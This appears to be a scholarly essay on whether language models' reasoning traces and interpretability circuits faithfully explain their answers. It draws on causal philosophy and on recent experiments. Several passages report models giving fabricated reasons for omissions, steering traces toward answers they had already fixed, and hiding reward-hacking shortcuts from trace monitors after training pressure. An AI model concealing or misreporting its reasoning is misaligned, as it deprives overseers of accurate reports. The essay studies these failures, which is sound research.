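Woodward distinguishes false explanations from ones that omit a real dependence, and a trace that leaves out the hint could be either. Suppose a model has to choose between two reasonable options. It considers a fact that favours C, but it would not have chosen C without the professor's opinion. If it also would not have chosen C without the fact, a trace that cites only the fact is true but omits a cause. If the fact made no difference, the trace is false.

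One trace can have both faults. After reading that a professor favours 657, a model might write 604 + 40 = 654 and then 654 + 3 = 657. If it got 654 by working backwards from 657, as Claude did with the cosine, the first step misrepresents where the number came from. The second step could still describe the model's reasoning accurately, if the model did use 654 to get 657, and a single verdict on the whole trace would miss this difference.

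The hint test can't distinguish a false trace from an incomplete one, because it doesn't check whether the reasons in the trace affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that a missing hint doesn't prove a trace is false. Their other tests show that many of these traces influenced the answer or stated something the model uses. But a false step can also influence an answer, so these tests don't show that the traces are true and merely incomplete.

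Every trace omits some causes, and some omissions are harmless, such as not mentioning that the model answered in English because the question was in English. An omission misleads when the missing factor caused the difference the reader is asking about. In a hint test, an omitted hint always misleads in this way, because researchers count only the cases where the model switched its answer. If we ask why the model answered 657 rather than 647, the professor's opinion is the most important thing to know.

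How much the trace explains also depends on how the hint affects the answer. If the hint acts only through the trace, removing it while keeping the trace fixed doesn't change the answer. A reader can see how the answer follows from the steps, but not why the model wrote those steps or what it would write without the hint. If the hint also affects the answer directly, even the link between the steps and the answer is unreliable, because the same steps might lead to a different answer under another prompt.

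Suppose a model screens job applications and rejects someone, and its reasoning trace gives only a short work history as the reason. The work history may be a real cause, and the applicant's name may be another. The trace would satisfy someone who asks what the applicant could improve, but it would mislead someone who asks whether the same application would have succeeded under a different name. Zaman and Srivastava point to research that removes demographic information from a hiring model's activations, which can reduce the influence of such factors even when they are missing from the trace. But the researcher has to suspect a particular factor first, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that current methods are poor at revealing influences the trace omits.

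### Injected reasons and later explanations

We rarely know which reasons in an ordinary trace the model acted on. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, avoided this problem by writing one of the reasons themselves. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, choosing 50 requests for which one item nearly always appeared. They then added a sentence to the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans.

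The researchers generated 45,000 responses, 15,000 of them without an injected reason. The expected item appeared in over 99% of those 15,000. With an extreme reason, it appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of those from two Qwen models. Mild reasons also lowered the rate, though DeepSeek-R1 still included the item 44% of the time. The request stayed the same throughout, so the injected text must have caused the change.

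Next, the researchers asked the models why the item was missing. The answers cited the extreme reason in 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. They cited the mild one in 14% of cases for the smaller Qwen model, 35% for DeepSeek-R1 and 71% for the larger Qwen model. The other answers often gave a made-up reason, for instance that the model had focused on scientists who worked mainly in the 20th century.

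These made-up reasons look false, not merely incomplete, because the models had almost always included the same item when nobody injected a reason to exclude it. The models gave them after writing the list, so they are evidence about later self-reports. The trace itself contained the real reason Einstein was missing.

Some details of the design may have lowered the rates. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 responses with an injected reason. In some of those, the item was still on the list, so there was no omission to explain. In a case study in the appendix, they also told DeepSeek-R1 that its reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. A model given that instruction might treat the injected reason as confidential and leave it out. When the researchers put the same words in the user's message instead, DeepSeek-R1 readily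 gave them as the reason.

### Requiring the steps and the answer to agree

An influential trace may still contradict the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, therefore combine two conditions. The first is stance consistency: the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer support the same conclusion, or the model explains why it changed position. The second is causal influence, which they test by starting the model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a different conclusion and checking whether its later reasoning or answer changes. A model passes on a question only if its output is stance-consistent whether or not the flawed argument is inserted, and the argument has some influence.

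They tested 12 open models with 7,186 questions from seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. The models failed in 49.7% of the cases that counted. The average pass rate was 70% for legal questions but 28% for mathematics and 24% for code. GPT-OSS-20B, the model that answered 647, passed on 25% of the mathematics questions. Most failures came from inconsistency after the researchers added the flawed argument, not from a lack of influence. For example, a model might continue the flawed argument and then give the right answer without explaining the change.

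This is useful evidence that an answer can fail to depend on the steps above it. But a high score doesn't show that a model reasons well, since it can pass by following the flawed argument to a wrong answer. A model can also fail despite being open about what it did. If it points out the planted mistake and returns to its original conclusion, the test's definition of influence counts the argument as having none, because neither the model's reasoning nor its answer has changed from the ordinary run.

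### Scoring only the correct answers

Some studies test only the traces that led to correct answers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this can distort the results. Let C be 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if its answer changes in the right way after an edit. The average of A over all problems is E[A]. Over the correctly answered ones, it is E[AC] / E[C]. The difference between the two is:

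Δ = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Leaving out the wrong answers therefore raises the score if a model is more likely to respond correctly to the edit when it got the original problem right.

The researchers tested this with arithmetic problems for which a program could calculate the right answer to both versions. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, answered 51.5% of 1,000 original problems correctly. It responded correctly to the edit in 50.7% of all cases and in 58.1% of those where it had got the original right, which implies a rate of about 43% on the rest. Excluding problems where the model got the original wrong also raised the scores of three other models by 1.6 to 6.0 percentage points, though only one of these increases was statistically significant on its own.

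Part of the reason is that some problems are easier in both versions. Differences in the number of operations that the researchers could edit accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained.

The design includes a placebo edit, which changes how a problem looks without changing its meaning or answer. A placebo is a good idea for any editing test. If we replace "644" with "654" and the answer changes, the new number may be responsible, or the edit may have disturbed the model in some other way. Rewriting "644" as "six hundred and forty-four" would help tell these two explanations apart. Pan and Pan used the placebo to check their set of problems but did not report how individual models responded to it.

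The scores have a more basic flaw as measures of faithfulness. The model received each version as a separate problem, so the edit changed the question and not the trace the model had already written. A model could respond correctly by solving the new problem from scratch, whether or not it relied on any written steps. The formula is sound for any pair of outcomes, and the experiment shows that the bias can be sizeable, but it doesn't show how much the models' answers depended on their traces.

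### From influence to a true account

If a test of the trace succeeds, we know that the text mattered to the answer, but many tests don't check whether it mattered in the way the text describes. The filler test, for example, counts any change in the answer as a success, even a change to something unrelated.

The steps for 204 + 443 imply a specific result for each edit. If the model adds 3 to 644 to get its last total, replacing 644 with 654 and letting the model write the rest should give 657. Replacing the 3 with a 5 should give 649. Changing 604 while holding 644 fixed should not change the answer. If the first edit gave 651, the text would have affected the answer, but the model would not have been doing the sum it wrote down. If the answer stayed at 647 whenever we kept the trace's final total at 647, however we edited the earlier steps, the model would only have been copying that total.

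A researcher who makes several such edits can check whether the answer depends on the steps in the way the trace describes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) observes that most methods judge a whole response or model, so they don't show what individual steps do. Checking that the answer is correct can't replace testing the steps, because, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out, a trace can help a model get the right answer without being a valid derivation of it.

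Even a full set of successful edits doesn't show how the model carried out each step. The model wrote 604 + 40 = 644 as a single step, but it may have got 644 by adding column by column, or by combining a rough total with a last digit, as Claude did with 36 and 59. Both methods would give the right total for any numbers, so no edit to the text could distinguish them as long as the model adds correctly. To tell which one it used, a researcher would have to change the activations inside the model.

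## Invariance: whether the dependence survives testing, new inputs and further training

If a model answers 657 after a researcher changes "644" to "654" in its trace, the answer depended on that step under those conditions. The dependence might also hold for other sums, in longer traces and after further training, or only for that prompt. Woodward calls a relationship invariant to the extent that it holds under such changes, and he thinks explanations are deeper when they rest on more invariant relationships.

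### Degrees of invariance

A generalisation can survive many changes without explaining anything. In 1997, Woodward gave the example "All the coins in my pocket are dimes", which stays true whatever the weather. To test whether being in the pocket makes a coin a dime, we have to put in a different kind of coin, and it does not become a dime. An invariant generalisation has to hold when we intervene on the factors it mentions, and has to predict the effect correctly.

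An explanation can apply to many cases without being invariant. For example, "The answer matches the last total in the trace" could be true of a million runs on many kinds of problems and still fail the first time someone edits the total.

Invariance comes in degrees because a relationship can hold under some interventions and not others. The equation relating a plant's height to water and fertiliser, for example, fails if someone heats the plant to 1000°C. Coulomb's law also fails at distances small enough for quantum effects to matter. Woodward thinks we can use either one to explain what happens within its limits, even if we can't say exactly where those limits are. One relationship is clearly more invariant than another if it holds under all the same interventions and some more. But if one holds when we reword a question and the other holds when we change the numbers in it, there may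 be no answer as to which is more invariant.

Woodward describes a further kind of invariance that matters for experiments on traces. The plant equation might be:

Height = a₁W + a₂F + U

Here W is the amount of water, F is the amount of fertiliser and U covers other influences. The coefficients a₁ and a₂ are the effects of each extra unit of water and fertiliser. If water and fertiliser work by separate mechanisms, we should be able to change a₁ without changing a₂. Woodward calls this coefficient invariance, and he compares a system that has it to a machine whose parts we can change independently. He doesn't claim that every system has it, and a language model that can draw on both its trace and the question may well lack it.

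### Holding widely and stating the conditions

In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue that philosophers have used the word "stability" for two different virtues, breadth and guidance. A generalisation has more breadth than another if it holds in all the same circumstances and in others. It has more guidance if it states a condition that the other leaves out.

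Their example of breadth is a gene that makes people take risks. "The gene causes bungee jumping" is true only of carriers who can afford a jump and live near a place that offers one. "The gene causes risk-taking" is broader, because other carriers might drive recklessly instead. Their example of guidance is cholesterol, which causes heart disease only in its low-density form. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" is no broader than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", because both hold in exactly the same cases, but a doctor can use the more specific statement to work out which patients are at risk.

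The two virtues can conflict. A treatment might usually help patients with one variant of a gene, but help some patients with another variant and harm others. "The treatment causes recovery" covers everyone the treatment helps. "The treatment causes recovery in patients with the first variant" leaves out some of those people, but is safer to act on. Blanchard and colleagues think the better choice depends on what we want the explanation for.

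A broader relationship doesn't always answer more what-if questions. Pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, by causing a blood clot. The link from clot to embolism is broader than the link from pregnancy to embolism because it also covers clots caused by smoking, but we can't use it to tell what would have happened without the pregnancy. Similarly, in a trace, "the last written total determines the answer" might hold however the total got there, even if a researcher typed it in, but we can't use it to predict what the model would have answered to a different question.

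According to Blanchard and colleagues, knowing how a mechanism works often improves guidance because it helps us predict when a relationship will fail. If we know that a neuron signals to its neighbour by releasing molecules that bind to receptors, we can predict that a drug that occupies those receptors will block the signal. Looking inside a language model could similarly reveal when its answers will stop following its trace.

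### Editing 256 additions

To compare many runs, Kang and colleagues put 256 traces into one format, based on what GPT-OSS-20B usually writes, so that only the numbers differed. For 204 + 443, the trace gave the three sums already described, then the total after "So the sum is", and the total again in a reminder to output only that number.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed one number and looked at the next number the model produced. For example, if we change the 604 in "604 + 40" to 404, a model that does the addition it has written should continue with 444 instead of 644. Across five steps, the model followed the edit in 39.3% of cases on average. Even when the model only had to copy the finished total into "So the sum is", it used the changed total only about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one.

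Kang and colleagues inferred that in at least half of these cases the model's answer was already fixed independently of the trace. However, the model often gave some probability to both the edited and the original number, so the written text and some other source probably both contributed.

In the second experiment, the model finished the trace after the edit. Two people classified 60 of the continuations, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified all 3,072.

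| What the model did after the edit | People's labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Continued with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one case of an unnecessary step, the model was adding 252 and 175. After an edit replaced part of the sum with 500, the model subtracted 325 to get back to 427. In a case of the last kind, the steps for 148 + 753 led to 601, but the model answered 901.

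Kang and colleagues count both of these as justification, since the model seems to have steered the trace towards an answer it already had. They count carrying the error through as reasoning and, tentatively, openly correcting it as well. A test that checks only whether the final answer changes, like the one Lanham and colleagues used, could not distinguish a model that found and fixed the mistake from one that ignored its trace.

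Open corrections are also hard to interpret. The model may have recomputed the sum and got a different result, or it may have detected a conflict between the edited number and an answer it had already computed.

### How the model responds to an edit

The researchers suspected that the edits were changing how the model worked. They tested this on the step that produces 644 by patching in the edited number's activations, one layer at a time, instead of changing the text. Patching layers 5 to 19 mostly led the model to follow the edit, while patching earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place.

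They think the early layers detect that something is wrong with an edited number, and the model then relies on it less. A patch at layer 5 or later comes after this check. A patch in the last few layers has little effect because the model's next number is already determined by then. Patching every layer up to a given point produced a very similar pattern, which suggests that the sign that something is wrong is stored at the position of the edited number.

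The fourth experiment tested whether the model responds by changing where it attends. The researchers recorded attention patterns from 20 other addition problems, then forced the model to use them while it processed the edited traces. With patterns from unedited runs, the model followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it could attend freely. Imposing any recorded patterns might have had this effect, so the researchers also tried patterns from edited runs, and the model then followed the edit only 14.7% of the time.

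These figures are for one step, and not every other step gave such clear results. Freezing attention in the patterns from unedited runs generally increased how often the model followed edits, but when the model copied the total into "So the sum is", both kinds of frozen pattern made it follow edits less often. Kang and colleagues suggest that freezing attention itself does some damage, and that this step draws on many sources of the original answer.

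They also subtracted a direction in the activations that other researchers had linked to backtracking and that might represent something like doubt. This raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect. But edited and unedited activations hardly differed along that direction, so it is still unclear how the model registers an edit.

### Why such an edit is not a clean intervention

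Suppose we test whether someone relies on a shopping list by crossing out "milk" and writing "beer" in different handwriting. They notice the change and shop from memory. We can't conclude that they would have ignored the original list.

Woodward's 1997 definition requires that an intervention on X leave the relationships between Y and its other causes unchanged. The altered shopping list breaks this condition because it makes memory matter more. An edited trace breaks it if the edit makes the model rely more on the original question. Let w be the weight the model puts on the written numbers when it produces the next one, and 1 − w the weight it puts on everything else. The edit should change a written number without changing w, but Kang and colleagues' results suggest it also lowers w. If we treat their percentages as rough estimates, w is about 0.21 after an edit and about 0.73 when the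 model attends as it does in an ordinary run.

Another of their results helps explain the problem. The number 604 appears twice in the trace, as the result of the first sum and at the start of the next. When they changed only the first copy, the model's next total followed the edit 9.4% of the time, and when they changed only the second, it did so 21.1% of the time. When they changed both, it followed the edit every time, even though the trace then contained a false sum, such as 204 + 400 = 404. For this step, then, the disagreement between the copies mattered more than the bad arithmetic.

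The answer the user sees depends on the trace in a similar way. Altering only the last written total never changed that answer, but altering the last two totals changed it in 99.2% of cases.

We can describe this with a more detailed rule: the model uses the two copies when they agree and otherwise relies mostly on something else, probably the numbers in the question. This rule is more informative than "the model follows its trace" because it states when the model does so. It also treats the two copies as separate causes that interact. On this description, changing one copy is a valid intervention, and the shift towards the question is part of its effect. Whether an edit breaks Woodward's condition therefore depends partly on which variables the researcher chooses.

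### Whether the unedited trace explains the unedited answer

Kang and colleagues conclude that experiments on edited traces may not reveal the mechanism the model uses in ordinary runs. But changing both copies of 604 resembles an ordinary run more closely than changing only one, because the two copies still agree. With both changed, the model followed the written text even though the question still implied 644. This is good evidence that the written numbers are normally enough to determine the next total.

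A factor can be enough to produce an outcome without having produced it. In an ordinary run, the question and the trace both lead to 644, and either might have been enough alone. Woodward set such cases aside in 1997 by considering only explanations of general patterns. The double edits help explain one such pattern, how this model's totals depend on its earlier ones, but they don't establish how much the question contributed in a particular run on 204 + 443.

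The model's own mistakes could provide further evidence. Because the program picks tokens partly at random, a model will occasionally write a wrong total to which it gave a low probability. The random choice is independent of everything else that affects the answer, so it works much like an intervention without a researcher inserting text. Kang and colleagues found that the model always copied a total from the end of one sum to the start of the next, so a chance mistake would usually appear in both places unless the model corrected it first. If later totals carried these mistakes forward, that would support the trace explanation.

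Researchers could also check each edit for side effects by comparing the model's attention in edited and ordinary runs. An edit that barely changed the attention pattern would be a fairer test than one that shifted attention towards the question.

### Other models, tasks and places in the trace

Even a clear result for these additions might not hold with other instructions or models. When Kang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B different instructions, or used a small DeepSeek model, the model followed the edit either nearly always or almost never for most steps.

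Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested three small models on matching brackets, simple logic and school mathematics. They put an error into one step, deleted all the later steps, and measured how much less confident the model became in the right answer. Confidence here is a margin, M, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best alternative. The effect of the error is:

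D = 100 × (M before − M after) / |M before|

For example, if the margin falls from 4 to 1, D is 75. A value of 0 means the error made no difference, and a negative value means it made the model more confident in the right answer. The researchers also divide each margin by the typical spread of the model's scores, but this cancels out of the ratio.

On school mathematics, D was about 96 for the DeepSeek and Llama models and 61.5 for Gemma. On the logic problems, it was 84.3 for DeepSeek, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma, although Gemma answered 99% of them correctly. The claim that the answer depends on the trace therefore does not generalise very broadly, even among models of similar size working on the same problems. To be useful, it has to specify the model and the kind of problem.

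Ye and colleagues also argue that the influence of a trace decays towards its end. They define a "reasoning horizon" as the step, other than the first, where an error has the largest average effect, and place it 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. They suggest that the steps after it contribute little and that developers could cut them.

The evidence for this is mixed. Going by the trace lengths they list, the horizon falls in that range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task. For DeepSeek and Llama on the logic problems, the horizon is the last step, so there is no decay. The design also makes a small effect hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge. Because they delete everything after the error, an error late in the trace may have little effect because the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer. They also kept only problems that the models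 had answered correctly, and Pan and Pan showed that this kind of selection can distort such scores.

If the decay is real, it affects explanations of single answers. The last line of a trace usually states the conclusion most clearly, so a reader may take it as the reason for the answer when the answer was already fixed several steps earlier.

### Training that changes what a model writes

Further training can change how a model's written reasoning relates to what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, Google examined the model's disclosures about reward hacking, which is getting a good score without doing the task as intended, in an existing run.

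During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The rise in unmentioned shortcuts suggests that the model was disclosing less, whereas the fall in certain words alone could have meant that it was describing the same shortcuts differently. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the written reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the change may differ in other models.

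An invented example shows how this affects a reader. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20% of its runs and never mentions one it didn't take. If it leaves out 11.2% of its shortcuts, the chance that it took one in a run where it mentions none is:

(0.20 × 0.112) / (0.20 × 0.112 + 0.80) ≈ 2.7%

If the model leaves 36.4% of its shortcuts out of its traces, the chance that a trace mentioning no shortcut hides one rises to 8.3%. If shortcuts also become 26% more common, it rises to about 11%. A trace could therefore have exactly the same text before and after training, but be much weaker evidence after training that the model did the task properly.

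These figures concern what the trace reports about the model's reasoning. They don't show whether the model's answers had become less dependent on its written steps. A model could stop mentioning why it chose a particular method and still use every number it writes.

An explanation of a single answer can be correct even if it doesn't survive further training. If the written 644 helped to produce the answer 647, further training by OpenAI won't change that. On Woodward's account, a relationship that breaks down outside its limits can still explain what happens inside them. But people who read traces usually rely on a general claim, that this model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Training can make that claim false, so they need to check it again for each new version of the model.

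### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

The most advanced models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

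A model may still use a trace it doesn't need, as GPT-OSS-20B perhaps did when both copies of a total agreed. The findings weaken the argument that if a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out steps, those steps must contribute to the answer. As models improve, fewer problems are hard enough for this argument to apply, so a result about which problems require a trace is unlikely to hold from one generation of models to the next.

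Even when a stronger model still needs to write out its reasoning, it may need to write less. In the middle of a longer calculation, it could go straight from 204 + 443 to 647 without writing 604 or 644. Its trace might be accurate and every written number might affect the answer, but each step would cover more computation that a reader can't see. The reader could learn from the trace why the final result depended on 647, but not how the model got 647.

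The Institute also found that newer models are better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when asked to. The wording of a trace can therefore depend on instructions as well as on how the model solved the problem. If a model leaves a factor out of its trace, a reader needs to know whether something in the prompt led it to do so.

Changes in a model's design could have a larger effect. Korbak and colleagues argue that long chains of serial steps must pass through the text, but their argument assumes that information can return to a model's early layers only as written tokens. OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth" to reason partly outside the usual sequence of steps, according to a TechCrunch article based on a report in The Information and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). If the technique passes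 activations through the same layers repeatedly, as its name suggests, a long chain of reasoning could take place without appearing in the trace.

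## Testing whether a circuit explains the answer

When a model's reasoning doesn't appear in its trace, researchers have to look for it in the activations. A circuit could show, for example, how the model got 644 from 604 + 40, but researchers need a way to tell whether the circuit is correct. They usually test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model still behaves the same way.

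### Finding and scoring a circuit

The researcher first chooses a behaviour and a set of prompts that call for it, then searches the model's components and connections for the part responsible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program called ACDC patches each connection in turn and deletes it if the patch has little effect on the output. Faster methods estimate these effects instead of measuring them.

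The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification, to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

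To score the circuit, they compared the model's logits for the two names. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. In the full model, the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. The researchers then replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages taken from sentences about three unrelated people, which is called mean ablation. The difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10. If F(M) is the difference for the full model and F(C) the difference for the circuit, then:

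Share recovered = F(C) / F(M) = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 87%

This share is the circuit's faithfulness. Some researchers first subtract what remains when they ablate everything, written m(∅). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for instance, uses this version, where m is any measure of the behaviour:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In an invented example, the logit for 647 is 4.0 higher than the logit for 657 in the full model, 3.4 higher when only the circuit is working, and 1.0 higher when nothing is. The circuit recovers 85% by the first formula and 80% by the second.

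Completeness is the degree to which a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests it by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. If the difference in the example fell only to 2.5, half of the behaviour would have survived without the circuit. Wang and colleagues set a stricter test. For every set K of components in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave similar scores:

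F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)

Their third criterion, minimality, requires every component to make a difference, at least once the researcher has removed some others.

They explain why these extra criteria are needed with an imaginary model that has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, but it is only half of what the model uses. The completeness test shows that something is missing, because the full model still works when the researcher removes that circuit. "Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than in Jacovi and Goldberg's work. It measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's output, which a circuit could do by a different process from the model's.

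The circuit for the names task did fairly well on the other two criteria. Every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference in some test. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type, the circuit and the model responded similarly. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09. A simpler circuit came closer to the full model's score than the one they preferred, to within 0.1, but it was the worse explanation because it was much easier to show that it was incomplete.

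Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict how the model would respond to new prompts. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating Mary's name as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that did this, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. This supports the circuit in a way the score can't, because it shows how changing the input changes the answer. The researchers admit, though, that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

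### When removing the cause changes nothing

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally copy the name to the output started doing so. They selected eight of these heads and called them backup name movers. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

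If a component counts as a cause only when removing it changes the answer, the name movers barely qualify. Philosophers have long discussed cases like this, which they call preemption. In an example from Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, a trainee assassin shoots and kills a victim. His supervisor would have fired if he had lost his nerve. Let T be 1 if the trainee shoots, S be 1 if the supervisor shoots, and V be 1 if the victim dies:

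S = 1 − T

V = max(T, S)

The trainee did shoot, so T = 1, S = 0 and V = 1. If we set T to 0, S becomes 1 and the victim still dies. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, yet the shot clearly caused it.

Hitchcock's solution is to hold fixed what the supervisor actually did, which was not to shoot. If we set T to 0 and keep S at 0, the victim lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Woodward's 2003 book treats such cases in roughly the same way, as do Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

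A researcher can do the same in a network by recording the backup heads' activations in an ordinary run and holding them at those values while ablating the name movers. Wang and colleagues had already done something close to this when they first found the name movers by path patching, which changes what one head sends directly to the output while keeping the other heads unchanged. The backups can't respond then, and the name movers have a large effect.

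The remedy works only if the researcher knows about the backup. If we left the supervisor out of the equations, the trainee's shot would seem to make no difference. Nobody had a list of GPT-2's backup heads, and the researchers found them only because removing the name movers had so little effect.

Sometimes either of two causes would be enough on its own, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. If we remove the first rock and leave the second as it was, the bottle still breaks, so we have to test the first rock with the second one absent. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Removing any one of three connections left the model's accuracy on the names task at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing the connections one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered. The result is puzzling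 because the three connections form a single path, and we would expect cutting one link to do as much damage as cutting two.

### How the score depends on the test

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into the measurement, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and which token positions to change. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

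In a retest of the circuit for the names task, ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the circuit's score substantially, to a median well over 100% when the ablation followed the circuit's own token positions. A score over 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does. Replacing activations with those from one other prompt, instead of with an average, tended to lower the score.

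A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Suppose the logit difference on two prompts is 1 and 5 in the full model, and 2 and 4 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 3 / 3, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. The first figure suggests a perfect match, although the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found large differences between prompts in practice, so a circuit with a good average may not explain a particular answer.

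Some of these disagreements arise because the tests measure different things. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which removes everything the head contributes, including whatever leads the model to produce a name at all. Mean ablation keeps what the prompts have in common and removes only what varies between them. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for finding the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for finding the one that determines which name. In interventionist terms, the choice of ablation determines which contrast is being explained.

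The result of testing a circuit can depend on what replaces its neurons' activations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had a small Qwen model answer questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's answers depended on these neurons, but their nearly constant activations can't explain why it chose Paris for one question and Stockholm for another.

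Later work has improved circuits without fully solving this problem. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes an encouraging case, in which a model learned from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible made it go back to ordinary addition, whether by zero ablation, mean ablation or a third method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a substantial improvement in faithfulness for circuits made of very small components, but calls them "by no means maximally faithful". In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a better way of selecting connections brought only modest gains.

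*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Switching to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of two circuits for the same task to zero, while a third, in another model, kept an accuracy of 0.92. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes circuit faithfulness as "notoriously fragile".

### When several circuits pass

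Even if everyone agreed on one test, many circuits might pass it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) compares this to the problem of identifiability in statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. The model y = (a + b)x is not, because we might learn from data that a + b = 5 but never whether a is 2 or 3. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the standards for explaining networks determine a unique explanation.

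A researcher can search for an explanation in two ways. In "where then what", they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what algorithm it carries out. In "what then where", they start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps would.

The researchers tried both on networks small enough to check every candidate. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and its outputs would be identical either way.

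The first strategy found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had about 536 valid interpretations on average. That makes more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation for one very simple function. The second strategy found 159 perfect ways to match an algorithm to parts of the network.

Part of the reason may be that the function has only four possible inputs, so reproducing all its outputs is a weak test. But researchers have since found several circuits for one task in language models too. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits while penalising overlap with those they had already found. Two circuits for the names task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96 connections, yet each had 100% accuracy with everything else set to zero.

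Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads. Their test shows only that each circuit is enough when nothing else is working. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though more than 1,190 of the second circuit's connections remained. The two circuits are therefore not independent routes to the answer, because either both need the 96 connections they share or the rest of the network interferes with the second one.

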